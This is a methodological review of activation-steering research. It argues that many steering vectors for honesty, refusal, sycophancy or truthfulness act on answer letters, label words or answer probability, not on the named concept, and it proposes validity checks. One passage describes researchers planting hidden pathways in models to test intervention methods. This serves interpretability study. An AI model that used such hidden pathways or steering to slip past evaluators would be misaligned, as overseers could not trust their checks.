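Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, did this with option letters. They used NormBank, a dataset that classifies behaviour in context as taboo, normal or expected. For example, cooking food on a boat is expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer. Their prompts listed the options as A (taboo), B (normal) and C (expected), and they built vectors from the activations just before the answer.

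They then froze each vector and changed only the answer encoding, a method they call cross-encoding evaluation. Suppose A now means expected, B taboo and C normal. A vector that carries the concept "expected" should push the model towards A, while one that carries the letter previously used for "expected" should still push it towards C.

Gao and colleagues added the vectors to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, about three quarters of the way through the layers. They measured how much steering moved the log odds between the two answers in each contrast, and subtracted the effect of random vectors of the same length. The table gives the average over the four models.

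| Meaning of A / B / C | Push towards the old letter | Push towards the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The two columns have to agree under the original encoding, so the usual kind of test could not have revealed the problem. Under the other five encodings, the steering effect follows the letter more than the meaning.

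The second and third rows give the clearest test because every label changes its letter, whereas the last three rows swap two labels and leave one in place. If the vector pushed on letters alone, the meaning score averaged over the second and third rows would be minus half the letter score, or about −1.5. The actual average is −0.65, so part of the effect followed the meaning. Assuming the two effects add, the letter contributes about 3.6 points and the meaning about 1.2. Their sum, 4.8, is close to the 4.63 measured under the original encoding. By this rough estimate, three quarters of the apparent success came from the letter.

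The effect might instead have come from the option's position on the page. To test this, Gao and colleagues combined the six assignments with six row orders and three sets of symbols (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3), which makes 108 conditions. In every model, the vector's effect depended more on the symbol's place in its set, such as third for C or Z, than on the option's row. The effect was much weaker with X/Y/Z and 1/2/3, which suggests that much of it depended on the letters A, B and C themselves.

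Qwen2.5-7B was an exception in the results from the 108 conditions, with a larger push towards the meaning (2.20) than towards the symbol (1.55). In Mistral-7B, the push was 0.35 towards the meaning and 2.02 towards the symbol. The average over four models does not show this difference, which nobody has explained.

Failure to understand the new answer key probably doesn't fully explain the larger letter effect, because the letter effect also exceeded the meaning effect, on average, among the questions that a model had answered correctly under all six assignments. Across all questions, the models were correct only 47–51% of the time before steering, compared with 33% for guessing.

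Gao and colleagues then looked for the part of the vector responsible for the letter effect. They computed which directions in the activation change the logits of A, B and C relative to one another, and kept between 4 and 16 per model. The part of the vector along these directions accounts for only 15.4% of the vector's squared length, but on its own it produced 96.3% of the letter effect. The rest of the vector produced 1.0%.

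With the letter part removed, the rest of the vector hardly pushed towards the meaning either, so the removal did not reveal a concept vector. A vector built without examples, by subtracting one letter's output-matrix column from the other's, achieved 71% of the original letter effect.

On Social Chemistry 101, which asks whether an action is bad, ok or good, the average push instead followed the meaning more than the letter under all five reassignments. The difference may be due more to steering depth than to the dataset. The researchers steered three of the four models near the middle of their layers for this test, and when they steered at half depth on NormBank, the results slightly favoured the meaning there too. The fourth model, Qwen, favoured the meaning anyway. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, they steered in the later layers again. Qwen still followed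 the meaning, while the other three models followed the letter.

### What a better vector still did not do

Gao and colleagues also tried to build a better vector by extracting one under each of the six letter assignments and averaging them, which should cancel the effect of the letters. The balanced vector followed the meaning more than the letter in three of the four models, and in Mistral it followed the letter only slightly more. But the gain under the original encoding fell from 4.62 to 1.26, so a researcher who chose between the two vectors by their score on the original test would have picked the worse one.

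Steering can follow the meaning of a label without improving a model's judgement of the question. The researchers compared pairs of contexts that differ in a single detail, such as the chef and the engineer on the boat. Neither vector made the models better at telling which behaviour was more acceptable. A constant push towards "expected" would produce this result, because it would make that answer more likely for both the chef and the engineer.

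A separate test of published hallucination, refusal and sycophancy vectors in two Llama-2 models compared multiple-choice scores with free answers, which three judge models rated from 0 to 10. The refusal vector strongly raised the multiple-choice score, and swapping the option letters barely changed that effect. But the vector produced no measurable increase in refusals in the free answers. So even when swapping the letters rules out a letter bias, a vector may not change what the model does when it has no options to choose from.

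A multiple-choice test can also miss a vector that works. The sycophancy vector did not raise the multiple-choice score, but it made free-form answers more sycophantic by 1.11 points.

### Repairing what was not broken

Yuan and Vlachos tested a vector that seemed to fix a logical failure. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct correctly inferred that if Alice is a friend of Bob, then Bob is a friend of Alice. But it accepted that if Alice is married to Bob, then Alice is married to herself. On a test of 16,384 items, the model missed all 4,957 contradictions.

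Adding the vector at layer 13 of 16 brought accuracy on the contradictions to 100%. But the researchers deliberately applied it only to rules where "contradiction" is always the right answer, so a vector that made the model output "contradiction" for every input would also have scored 100%.

The Cross-Rule Transfer test applies the steering vector to rules the model already handles. If the vector improves the model's grasp of logic, these answers should stay correct. On 500 such items, where the right answer was always "entailment", accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and every error was a false "contradiction". A vector built from the model's failures on MNLI also lowered accuracy, to 35.4%, on items the model had mostly got right before.

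This rules out a clean repair but not a change in the concept, because a model that had become too ready to see contradictions would make the same mistakes. Another experiment in the paper gives better evidence. The model wrote out its reasoning before giving a label, so the researchers could steer either stage alone. Steering only during the reasoning fixed none of the contradictions, whereas steering only at the label fixed all of them. Since the effect doesn't require any change in the written reasoning, it is much more likely to be a preference for a word than a change in the concept.

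Yuan and Vlachos also compared the vector with a logit bias, which adds a fixed number to the logit of the target label without changing the activations. On three other reasoning benchmarks, the two methods gave identical accuracies of 50%, 29% and 46%. This match is not strong evidence that they work the same way, because the model answered "entailment" to every question before steering and "contradiction" to every question afterwards. Any two interventions that flipped every answer would give the same accuracies, however they worked.

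### Why the shuffled control succeeded

In one control, the researchers randomly labeled the examples "success" or "failure" and built a vector from the two groups. This vector also turned every "entailment" into "contradiction" and scored 100%. It should have had no effect, because the two groups did not differ systematically.

Yuan and Vlachos attribute this to the confound between success and label, but that can't be the whole explanation, because shuffling breaks the link between the groups and the words. The rest is probably explained by their method rescaling every vector to the same length before using it. Suppose there are 200 activations, and in half of them the model is about to write "contradiction". A random split might put 53 of these in one group and 47 in the other. Subtracting the averages then leaves 6% of the difference between the two words. If the activations vary mainly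 by upcoming word, this 6% is still the largest part of the shuffled vector, and rescaling restores it to full strength.

The remnant could just as easily have pointed towards "entailment", and the control would then have appeared to fail as expected. A single shuffled vector is therefore a poor control when one property dominates the activations. Random vectors of the same length and vectors at right angles to the original did not change the answers, so the direction mattered and not just the size of the disturbance.

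### How far to trust the repair study

Most of the evidence concerns one small model with an extreme failure. Yuan and Vlachos also tested Qwen-3.5-9B-Instruct, whose vector pushed towards "entailment" and raised accuracy on the entailment rules from 45.2% to 74.2%. This fits a label bias, and it shows that such a bias can look like progress. But the result is not a valid Cross-Rule Transfer test, because Qwen did not handle those rules well before steering. In a third model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, steering raised accuracy on the other benchmarks from near zero to between 94% and 100%. Without steering, the model had mostly failed to answer in a readable format, and the vector forced it to produce a label.

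The paper also contradicts itself about steering strength. The text says that no strength restores the detection of contradictions without ruining the entailment rules. But the table of strengths shows 100% accuracy at α = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, both on the original benchmark and on one of the others, and a collapse only at 1.5, the strength used in the main test. If these figures cover both contradictions and entailments, steering with the same vector at a lower strength fixed detection without ruining the rules. An appendix suggests that they cover only contradictions, but then the unsteered accuracy should be 0% rather than 69.6%, because the model detected no contradictions before steering. The finding that accuracy collapses at α = 1.5 still holds, but the paper hasn't shown that the collapse is unavoidable.

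The descriptions of the vector's source examples also conflict. According to one passage, the successes were almost all entailments and the failures almost all contradictions. According to an appendix, all the examples were contradictions, and the successes came from prompts containing worked examples. Only the second version explains why the vector pushed towards "contradiction", but it adds another confound, since the vector would then contain the difference between prompts with and without worked examples.

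Yuan and Vlachos infer from behaviour that the vector lies along the difference between the two label columns of W. They did not measure the angle between the vector and that difference, although they recommend that others do.

### Steering towards the likelier answer

A vector can also fail to represent the intended concept when no fixed word or letter is involved. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that directions labelled "correct", "safe" or "unbiased" track the probability the model already assigns to an answer.

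An answer basin is the set of all continuations that lead to the same answer, and its mass is their total probability. If a model solves a sum many times and reaches 12 in three quarters of its attempts and 15 in the rest, the masses are 0.75 and 0.25. Under the hypothesis, steering along such a direction should mainly help whichever answer had more mass at the start.

When a model can answer most of the questions in a set, the correct answer is usually also the one it assigns a higher probability. Correctness is then confounded with probability, much as the label confound involves a word. To separate the two, Yu and colleagues divided questions into aligned ones, where the model already gave the correct answer the higher probability, and conflict ones, where it gave a wrong answer the higher probability.

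The steering test used vectors for Gemma-3-4B, built from aligned questions only by subtracting activations on wrong answers from activations on correct ones. The same vectors were then applied to new questions from SafetyBench and BBQ, a test of social bias. The correct answer gained more probability than the wrong one on aligned questions, but the wrong answer gained more on conflict questions.

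A constant push towards one word can't explain this reversal, because the researchers scored the full text of each answer, and that text differs from question to question. The reversal is also a problem for using such a vector in practice, because the vector did harm on conflict questions, where the model prefers a wrong answer and needs correcting.

Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern with probes. They trained two sets of probes to recognise correct answers, one on aligned questions and the other on conflict questions, and tested both on the same new questions. Across four models and three datasets, the aligned probes always did better than ranking the answers by average log probability per token, and the conflict probes always did worse. Probes trained only on wrong answers, to pick the likelier of two, still chose the correct answer to 78% of science questions in Qwen2.5-7B.

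The paper's subtitle, "We are not probing or steering concepts", is stronger than these results support. The researchers built the steering vectors only from aligned questions, where the correct answer was always the more likely one, so the vectors were almost certain to pick up probability. When they used conflict questions instead, the resulting vectors pointed in nearly the opposite direction in a two-dimensional projection. This suggests that combining both kinds of question might cancel the probability component, as averaging over letter assignments reduced the letter component for Gao and colleagues. The paper includes no steering results for such a combined vector.

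The reversal was also shown in only one model, without a random vector for comparison. It concerns which answer gained more probability, not how often the model's final choice changed. Mathematics problems also fit the hypothesis less well. In a test with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a probe trained on conflict examples still picked a correct solution for 71% of problems, compared with 79% for the aligned probe. If these directions encoded only probability, the conflict probe should have learned to prefer unlikely answers and done much worse.

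### Where steering followed the meaning

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a vector can carry a concept across answer formats. It compares two ways of building a vector for a relation such as "is the opposite of". Both add up the outputs of a few attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention. Function vectors use the heads with the largest effect on the model's answers. Concept vectors use the heads whose output stays most similar when the same relation appears in a different format or language.

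In one test, Llama-3.1-70B was given a prompt that mixed English antonyms with French translations and ended with "salty". Without steering, it was more likely to output the French translation. An antonym function vector taken from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. A vector from French prompts instead raised the probability of the first syllables of French antonyms. A vector from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of "(" by 53 points, because the options in those prompts began with it.

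The concept vectors from all three formats raised "sweet", by 49, 54 and 35 points. Across all tests, they gave smaller gains than function vectors when the format matched, but more consistent gains when it did not. Both methods used prompts in all the formats to choose their heads, yet they chose almost entirely different heads. The heads with the largest effect on the model's answers therefore seem to handle both the format and the relation.

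Another case is backtracking, where a model stops and goes back on an earlier step in its reasoning. A vector could cause this simply by raising the logits of words associated with backtracking. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) tested that explanation by multiplying its vectors by the output matrix. The vector from layer 10 did not point to backtracking words, but it still made the model backtrack. Vectors from later layers did point to such words and steered less well. These results are hard to explain by a direct increase in the logits, and they fit Gao and colleagues' finding that letters took over only in the later layers.

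It isn't clear how well these findings hold for larger models. Gao, Yuan and Yu and their colleagues steered no model with more than 13 billion parameters, and most of their evidence comes from tasks with a short list of possible answers. But size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. Opiełka and colleagues tested models of up to 72 billion parameters and found that function vectors taken from French prompts pushed the larger models towards French words but had a negligible effect on the smaller ones.

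## Can a reading from inside the model serve as the check?

A model's answers can be misleading, because a vector that only makes a letter or a word more likely can look as if it had changed the concept. An alternative is to look for the concept in the activations with a linear probe, which multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results. A high total means the concept is probably present. The probe works without questioning the model (asking a model about its own state brings separate problems) and without disturbing its run, so it seems to be the unobtrusive measure that psychologists have long wanted.

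But if the researcher reads the probe at the layer where the vector goes in, the check is circular.

### Why the reading rises whatever the vector means

Call the probe's weights w. The reading is w·h before steering and w·(h + αv) afterwards, so it changes by

w·(h + αv) − w·h = α(w·v)

The formula no longer contains the activation h, and it doesn't include anything the model does after this layer. So the reading shifts by the same amount on every prompt, even if no later layer uses v.

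Suppose an activation holds only two numbers, the probe's weights are (1, 0.5), and a reading above 3 counts as honest. A prompt with the activation (1, 1) gives a reading of 1.5. Adding the honesty vector (2, 0) at α = 2 raises the reading by 4, to 5.5, which passes the check. A random vector of the same length, (1.2, −1.6), raises the reading by only 0.4 for each unit of α, but at α = 4 the reading is 3.1, which also passes. Half of all random vectors raise the reading when added, and the other half raise it when subtracted.

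In a real model, a random vector is nearly at right angles to the probe, so it has to be much longer to pass. When each activation has 4,096 numbers, a random vector typically moves the reading 1/64 as far as a vector of the same length that points along the probe. To shift the reading by the average gap between honest and dishonest activations, it would have to be about 64 times as long as that gap. Researchers sometimes use vectors that long, as Shih and colleagues did in one of their tests.

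Usually, though, the vector and the probe come from the same examples, which makes w·v large and positive. If the probe is the difference in means, w = v, and the reading rises by α times the squared length of v, which is positive whenever α is. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, call this "spoofing" the presence of the concept. The rise confirms that the researcher added the vector, but not that the model's representation of the concept changed.

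### Do rising emotion readings verify an emotion vector?

*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) uses a reading of this kind as part of its evidence that emotion vectors work. Jeong steered nine small models by adding an emotion vector at every layer while the model generated text. The "activation delta" is the steered activation's projection onto the emotion vector minus the original activation's projection. All 45 deltas, one for each model in each of five scenarios, had the expected sign. But each addition of the vector pushes the delta toward that sign by arithmetic, and the study includes no deltas from random vectors for comparison.

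The deltas ranged from +16 in a Llama model to +7,591 in Gemma-3-1B. Jeong attributes much of this range to the shape of Gemma's activation space, in which nearly all activations point the same way. The strength of the intervention probably matters too, because Jeong multiplied each vector by the size of the model's activations. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, report variances which imply that activation values vary roughly 600 to 800 times as widely in Gemma-3-12B as in Llama-3.1-8B. These models are larger than Jeong's, so the comparison is only suggestive.

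The deltas are only partly circular. In GPT-2, the reading and the text changed at the same steering strength, whereas the arithmetic alone would produce a steady rise. This is most likely because the model was by then processing its own calmer text. That part of the reading reflects a real change, but it results from the text and so can't serve as an independent check on the text.

The study's independent evidence comes from a separately trained emotion classifier, whose only input was the text and which detected the expected shift in 37 of 40 scenarios. This is good evidence that steering changed the output's emotional tone, but weaker evidence that it changed the intended emotion. For example, adding the vector for calm to GPT-2 raised the classifier's probability of joy from 0.001 to 0.527. At high strengths, some models also just repeated emotion words, as in "contentment contentment",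 which a classifier may well label as emotion.

### Making the reading informative

A better probe is trained on different examples from the vector's, with different wording and answer formats, so that it doesn't share the vector's accidental features. The researcher should also train the same kind of probe on randomly shuffled labels, to see how much accuracy comes from the probe's flexibility. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) notes that this standard has not been adopted for the type of direction used in much work on truthfulness and steering. The paper also draws on generalizability theory, which psychologists developed to measure how much a score depends on the particular questions asked. For probes, this means building each one from several prompts and measuring how much the reading depends on the choice of prompts.

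Reading the probe at a later layer helps, but less than one might expect, because the residual stream is a running sum and still contains αv. If w′ is a probe at a later layer, its reading changes by

α(w′·v) + w′·(change in what the layers in between added)

Only the second term reflects anything the model computed. The first is the same arithmetic as before, so a researcher can calculate it and subtract it.

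An injected vector stays in the residual stream's running sum, so even a random vector would remain readable in later layers unless those layers added something that pointed the other way. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that the projection onto the injected direction decayed exponentially over later layers, so the model must have cancelled much of the injected vector. This makes a late reading a harder test than one at the steered layer, but it still needs random vectors for comparison, to show how much of a meaningless vector would have survived.

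A reading from a late layer can also miss a real effect. Sinii and colleagues found that steering at different layers improved a model's performance at mathematics about equally. But the shift that an early vector produced in later layers was nearly at right angles to those layers' own steering vectors, so a probe pointing along one of those vectors would have detected almost none of it.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a more convincing internal check, in which they edited one quantity and read a different one that theory predicts from it. They gave language models long strings of letters from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states and emits a letter at each step. An ideal predictor tracks the probability of each hidden state given the letters so far. These probabilities, called the belief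 state, determine the chances for the next letter. For example, if one state emits F 90% of the time and the other 20%, a belief of 50/50 gives F a 55% chance, and a belief of 90/10 gives it 83%.

The researchers edited the belief state at one layer and used probes in later layers to read the log probabilities of the next letter. After edits beyond roughly the first third of the layers, these probes mostly showed the values that the new belief implied. The model's actual predictions also moved towards those values, most reliably after edits in the final third. Inserting a random belief did not move the predictions towards the target. After edits in early layers, later layers erased the new values and restored the old ones, which the carried-over vector alone would not do.

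Even this check is partly circular, because the next-letter probabilities are a simple linear function of the belief, so editing the belief edits them too. Balcells and colleagues therefore also steered along directions that change the belief but leave the next-letter probabilities alone. This still had a distinctive effect on later representations, but whether it influences predictions further ahead is unresolved. The later readings were also weaker in the Gemma models. This kind of check is hard to apply to honesty, because there is no theory of what a slightly more honest model must compute next.

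A tool that reads activations without depending on a single direction might be more widely useful. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) studies a system that turns activations into written descriptions. The researchers steered a Qwen model with vectors for dozens of concepts as it processed web documents. The system then described the resulting activations, and a judge model recorded whether the description mentioned the concept. The researchers left out xylophones because that vector didn't make Qwen talk about them. The experiment was meant to test the describing system, but the same procedure could check a vector. Although a random vector can raise a linear probe's reading, it is unlikely to produce a description of the right concept.

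### Vectors that detect a concept but steer it backwards

Even an accurate probe may not be useful for controlling the concept it detects. Torop and colleagues built difference-in-means vectors for the outputs of single attention heads. Some of these vectors separated texts with a concept from texts without it well, yet adding them made the model show less of the concept. One wealth-seeking vector in Qwen 2.5 14B ranked a random pair of examples correctly 97% of the time, but the model's wealth-seeking score fell steadily as the steering strength α rose.

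Torop and colleagues found three such inverted vectors for each of 15 combinations of model and concept. They picked the most inverted ones out of many heads, so the 45 cases show that inversion happens but not how often. Inversion also appears to matter in practice. Inference-Time Intervention, a well-known method, steers the heads that detect a concept best. In Gemma 3 12B, using it to promote truthfulness left the truthfulness score at 0.71, and using it to suppress truthfulness raised the score to 0.75. Reversing the vectors that appeared to be inverted changed the scores to 0.82 for promotion and 0.65 for suppression. Such reversals improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments.

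Torop and colleagues identified the inverted vectors with readings from other heads in later layers, taken on the question before the model wrote anything. The reading at the steered head rises for every vector because the vector is added there. In the later heads, regular vectors tended to raise the readings and inverted ones to lower them, and the sign of the average reading classified 81% of vectors correctly. Later heads provide a better check than the steered head because they compute their outputs from the residual stream instead of simply carrying the vector forward. Torop and colleagues don't claim to explain the inversion, but later layers may respond to some heads by counteracting the concept.

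Noise is a more ordinary reason why the best probe and the best steering vector differ. Suppose honesty affects only the first of two numbers, but noise unrelated to honesty affects both, with a correlation of 0.9. The best probe then has weights of (1, −0.9), because subtracting 0.9 times the second number cancels the shared noise. Steering with (1, −0.9) would also lower the second number, which has nothing to do with honesty.

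Sadeghi and Becker tested this with a family of directions

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹v

where v is the difference in means, Σ records how activations vary among examples of the same class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for noise, and a very large λ gives back v. They compared the directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on neutral text equally. At the main layer of each model, the best probe was never the best steering vector. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions lay at least as close to v as the best probing directions did.

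The check is still circular with the better probe, because w_λ·v is positive for every λ. In the two-number example, with v = (2, 0), the noise-cancelling probe's reading still rises by 2 for each unit of α.

A vector can also steer a model without making the answer readable from its activations. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors on 72 combinations of task and model. Applying the output matrix directly to the activations revealed the answer in 61 of them, and a trained version of this method revealed one more. A small neural network recovered the answer in five of the remaining ten, and no method recovered it in the other five. The shuffled-label control was needed because in six cases the network scored highly on both real and shuffled labels, so its high score on the real labels was not evidence about the activations.

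The opposite error is to assume that a model uses a quantity because it is readable. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) looked for the intermediate results of a calculation inside a transformer. Probes recovered them almost perfectly, but many were already substantially readable before training, when the model could not have been using them to solve the task.

### Can different vectors have the same effect?

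Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can never single out one vector as the direction of a concept. For small changes,

steered logits ≈ original logits + αJv

where J is a matrix that describes how the logits respond to changes at the steered layer. If some vector u has no effect on the logits, so that Ju = 0, then J(v + u) = Jv. Adding u, or any multiple of it, gives a different vector with the same output.

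The algebra is correct, but J varies from prompt to prompt, so u would have to be invisible on all of them. The paper estimates that 94% of the dimensions at Llama-3.1-8B's middle layer are invisible, because natural activations hardly vary along them. But pushing along such a direction may still change the output a great deal. The paper acknowledges that it did not directly verify that low variation and invisibility coincide.

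The paper's experiments are weaker than they look. Adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector v barely changed how classifiers scored the text for five traits such as politeness. But an appendix compares the logits, using random vectors the same length as v. In Qwen2.5-3B, the random vector moved the logits by 41 for formality and 118 for truthfulness, while steering itself moved them by 44 and 113. The random vector therefore changed the logits about as much as steering did, but the classifiers didn't detect the change.

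Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that replacing v with a random vector moved the logits more than adding a vector did. In Qwen, the shift from adding was 0.67 to 0.73 times the shift from replacing. But geometry alone would give a ratio of about 0.71, because adding a perpendicular vector as long as v moves the activation by the length of v, while replacing v with that vector moves it by √2 times that length.

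The paper's most striking pair of vectors pointed in roughly opposite directions (a cosine similarity of −0.54) but produced similar sentiment scores in Llama. The test compared the two steered outputs with each other, so the scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect. That may have happened here, because the second vector was a principal component, the direction along which activations vary most, and its sign is arbitrary. In a further test across different kinds of prompts, adding a perpendicular vector did produce sizeable differences of about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness.

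Directions aren't freely interchangeable, either. When Sinii and colleagues trained new vectors at right angles to their original one, none matched its performance. The evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. Two vectors with the same score on a trait may change the rest of the output differently, so equal scores don't show that they carry the same concept.

### States the model never reaches on its own

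Researchers train probes on activations from ordinary text, but steering can produce activations unlike any of these. Since the probe's reading rises in proportion to the steering strength α, a strong enough vector will give any answer a higher honesty reading than the most honest text in the probe's training set. Later layers might also process an unnatural activation through a route that ordinary text never uses, and still produce the expected behaviour.

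Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this could fool a researcher who copies part of an activation from one prompt to another. Suppose an activation holds two numbers. The first tracks the concept, but later layers don't use it. The model's output equals the second, which is always zero on ordinary text. Prompt A gives (1, 0) and prompt B gives (−1, 0).

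Now the researcher replaces B's component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 with A's. The two components differ by √2, so the operation adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1) to B, which becomes (0, 1). The output changes from 0 to 1. The diagonal direction correlates with the concept only through the first number and changes the output only through the second, and the unedited model never connects the two. The researcher could therefore mistake this direction for the place where the model stores the concept.

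Makelov and colleagues reported a real case in GPT-2, using sentences where the model must work out which of two people receives something. They trained a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They called this an interpretability illusion. They also found a direction in the residual stream that did encode the order, and argued that the residual stream is less prone to such illusions.

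Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that the test for an illusion also rejects correct explanations. The test splits a direction into a part that doesn't affect the next layer and a part that does, then checks whether the second part works alone. Wu and colleagues applied it to a toy network that turns an input x into the three numbers (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. The third number carries the signal. When x = 1, replacing the third number with its value for x = 5 changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. But the direction (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Using the second part alone gives an output of only 1.8, so the test wrongly classifies the correct direction as an illusion.

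They also considered the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because swapping along directions in the MLP layers produced the intended answer in at most 4.2% of cases. In their view, such cases reflect how networks represent information and shouldn't be called illusions. The reply discredits the test, but it doesn't rule out that an intervention can succeed through a route the model doesn't normally use, and that possibility is what matters for a manipulation check.

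Later work shows that interventions often produce unnatural activations. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found activations outside the natural distribution with three popular methods, including one based on differences in means. They give a geometric reason. If natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. They call a departure from the natural distribution harmless if later layers ignore it and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways, and add that the harm depends on what the researcher claims.

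*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested whether genuine successes can be told apart from interventions that succeed through a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen planted such pathways in four models of up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt, and switching them off showed exactly which interventions had relied on them. The distance between an edited activation and its nearest natural neighbours did not separate the two kinds of success. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to produce activations *closer* to natural ones than genuine successes did.

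Checking neurons further along in the model worked better. Liu and Chen forced these neurons to stay within the ranges they show in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. This detected the planted pathways well when the pathways drove single neurons out of range, but much less reliably when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

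Trained directions were especially likely to rely on a planted pathway. On the pronoun task, when the pathway drove neurons out of range, 81–100% of their successes depended on it. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard methods relied on out-of-range activity, and at most 0.2% did for differences in means. This is reassuring for simple steering vectors, but the check would have caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which every neuron stayed in range. The interventions also changed only one token's activation in short grammatical tasks, whereas steering often changes the activations of every token in a long answer.

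Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, try to prevent unnatural states by changing the path that steering takes. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for questions about days of the week form a loop, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday. Ordinary steering moves the activation in a straight line across the loop. Along this line, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and on some tasks the combined probability of unrelated words exceeded that of any single valid answer. When the researchers moved the activation around the loop instead, the model's answer passed through the days in order.

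The method requires activations for a series of answers that the researcher can map, such as days, months, letters or ages. Honesty and sycophancy have no such agreed series. Even with a map, keeping activations close to natural ones doesn't prove that the model used its normal mechanism, because Liu and Chen's planted pathways often worked with such activations too.

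## Did the intervention change anything else?

An honesty vector might keep working when the option letters change but also make the model more cautious, more long-winded or less competent. Any of these side effects could produce the result the researcher attributes to honesty. A check on honesty alone can't reveal them, so the researcher also has to measure what else changed.

### Agreement where it should exist, and only there

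Psychologists in the 1950s faced a similar question about how to tell whether a questionnaire measures anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, answered that we know a construct by its lawful relations to other constructs and to observable things. Anxiety, for example, should rise before an exam, go together with a fast pulse and have little to do with vocabulary. We can trust a questionnaire to the extent that its scores fit this network of expected relations.

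Trochim points out in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that the idea came without a practical method. Campbell and Fiske (1959) supplied one in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. The researcher measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and correlates every measure with every other.

Suppose people rate their own anxiety and anger, and observers rate both as well. A correlation of 0.6 between self-rated and observer-rated anxiety is convergent evidence, because two methods of measuring the same construct give similar results. A correlation of only 0.2 between self-rated anxiety and observer-rated anger is discriminant evidence, because measures of different constructs are weakly related.

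The correlation between self-rated anxiety and self-rated anger might be 0.5. It would exceed 0.2 because both scores come from questionnaires, and some people tick high numbers on every questionnaire. If it were 0.7, higher than the correlation between different measures of anxiety, the scores would depend more on how people fill in questionnaires than on what they feel.

Psychologists cite these ideas far more often than they apply them. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers test a measure against a network of expected relations, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

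### The effect matrix

The same layout works for interventions if effects replace correlations. Each row is an intervention, each column is a measure, and each entry is

effect = (average score with the intervention) − (average score without it)

Dividing each column by the spread of its scores without steering puts the columns on a common scale. Here is an invented matrix for two vectors that work as named:

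| Vector added | Honesty, multiple choice | Honesty, free text | Caution, multiple choice | Caution, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Caution | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The diagonal entries, which show each vector's effect on measures of its own concept, should be the largest. A vector that mostly favours an option letter would instead have large effects in both multiple-choice columns and almost none in free text. The Llama-2 refusal vector that raised a multiple-choice score without producing more refusals in free answers would be easy to spot.

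Dominance requires the honesty vector to move honesty more than it moves anything else (comparing along the row) and more than other vectors move honesty (comparing down the column). Researchers who look only along the row can be misled by a measure that responds to almost any intervention.

The other entries don't all have to be zero. A model that becomes more honest should admit more often that it doesn't know something, so a rise in admitted uncertainty supports the label "honesty" and the lack of one counts against it. But researchers can make almost any side effect look natural afterwards, so they need to write down beforehand which entries should rise, fall or stay near zero.

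If an entry should stay near zero, its confidence interval has to exclude every effect large enough to explain the outcome. A non-significant result isn't enough, because a small or noisy test can produce one even when there is a real effect.

### Sixty-seven behaviours at once

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* measured a matrix of this kind for 67 behaviours, such as conciseness, empathy and detecting harmful intent. The researchers built a difference-in-means vector for each behaviour in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They steered with every vector on 96 prompts, at five strengths with four samples per strength, producing about 128,000 answers per model. A judge model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, most of them on a scale from 1 to 4. Each entry in the matrix is the slope of the score against steering strength, multiplied by the range of strengths.

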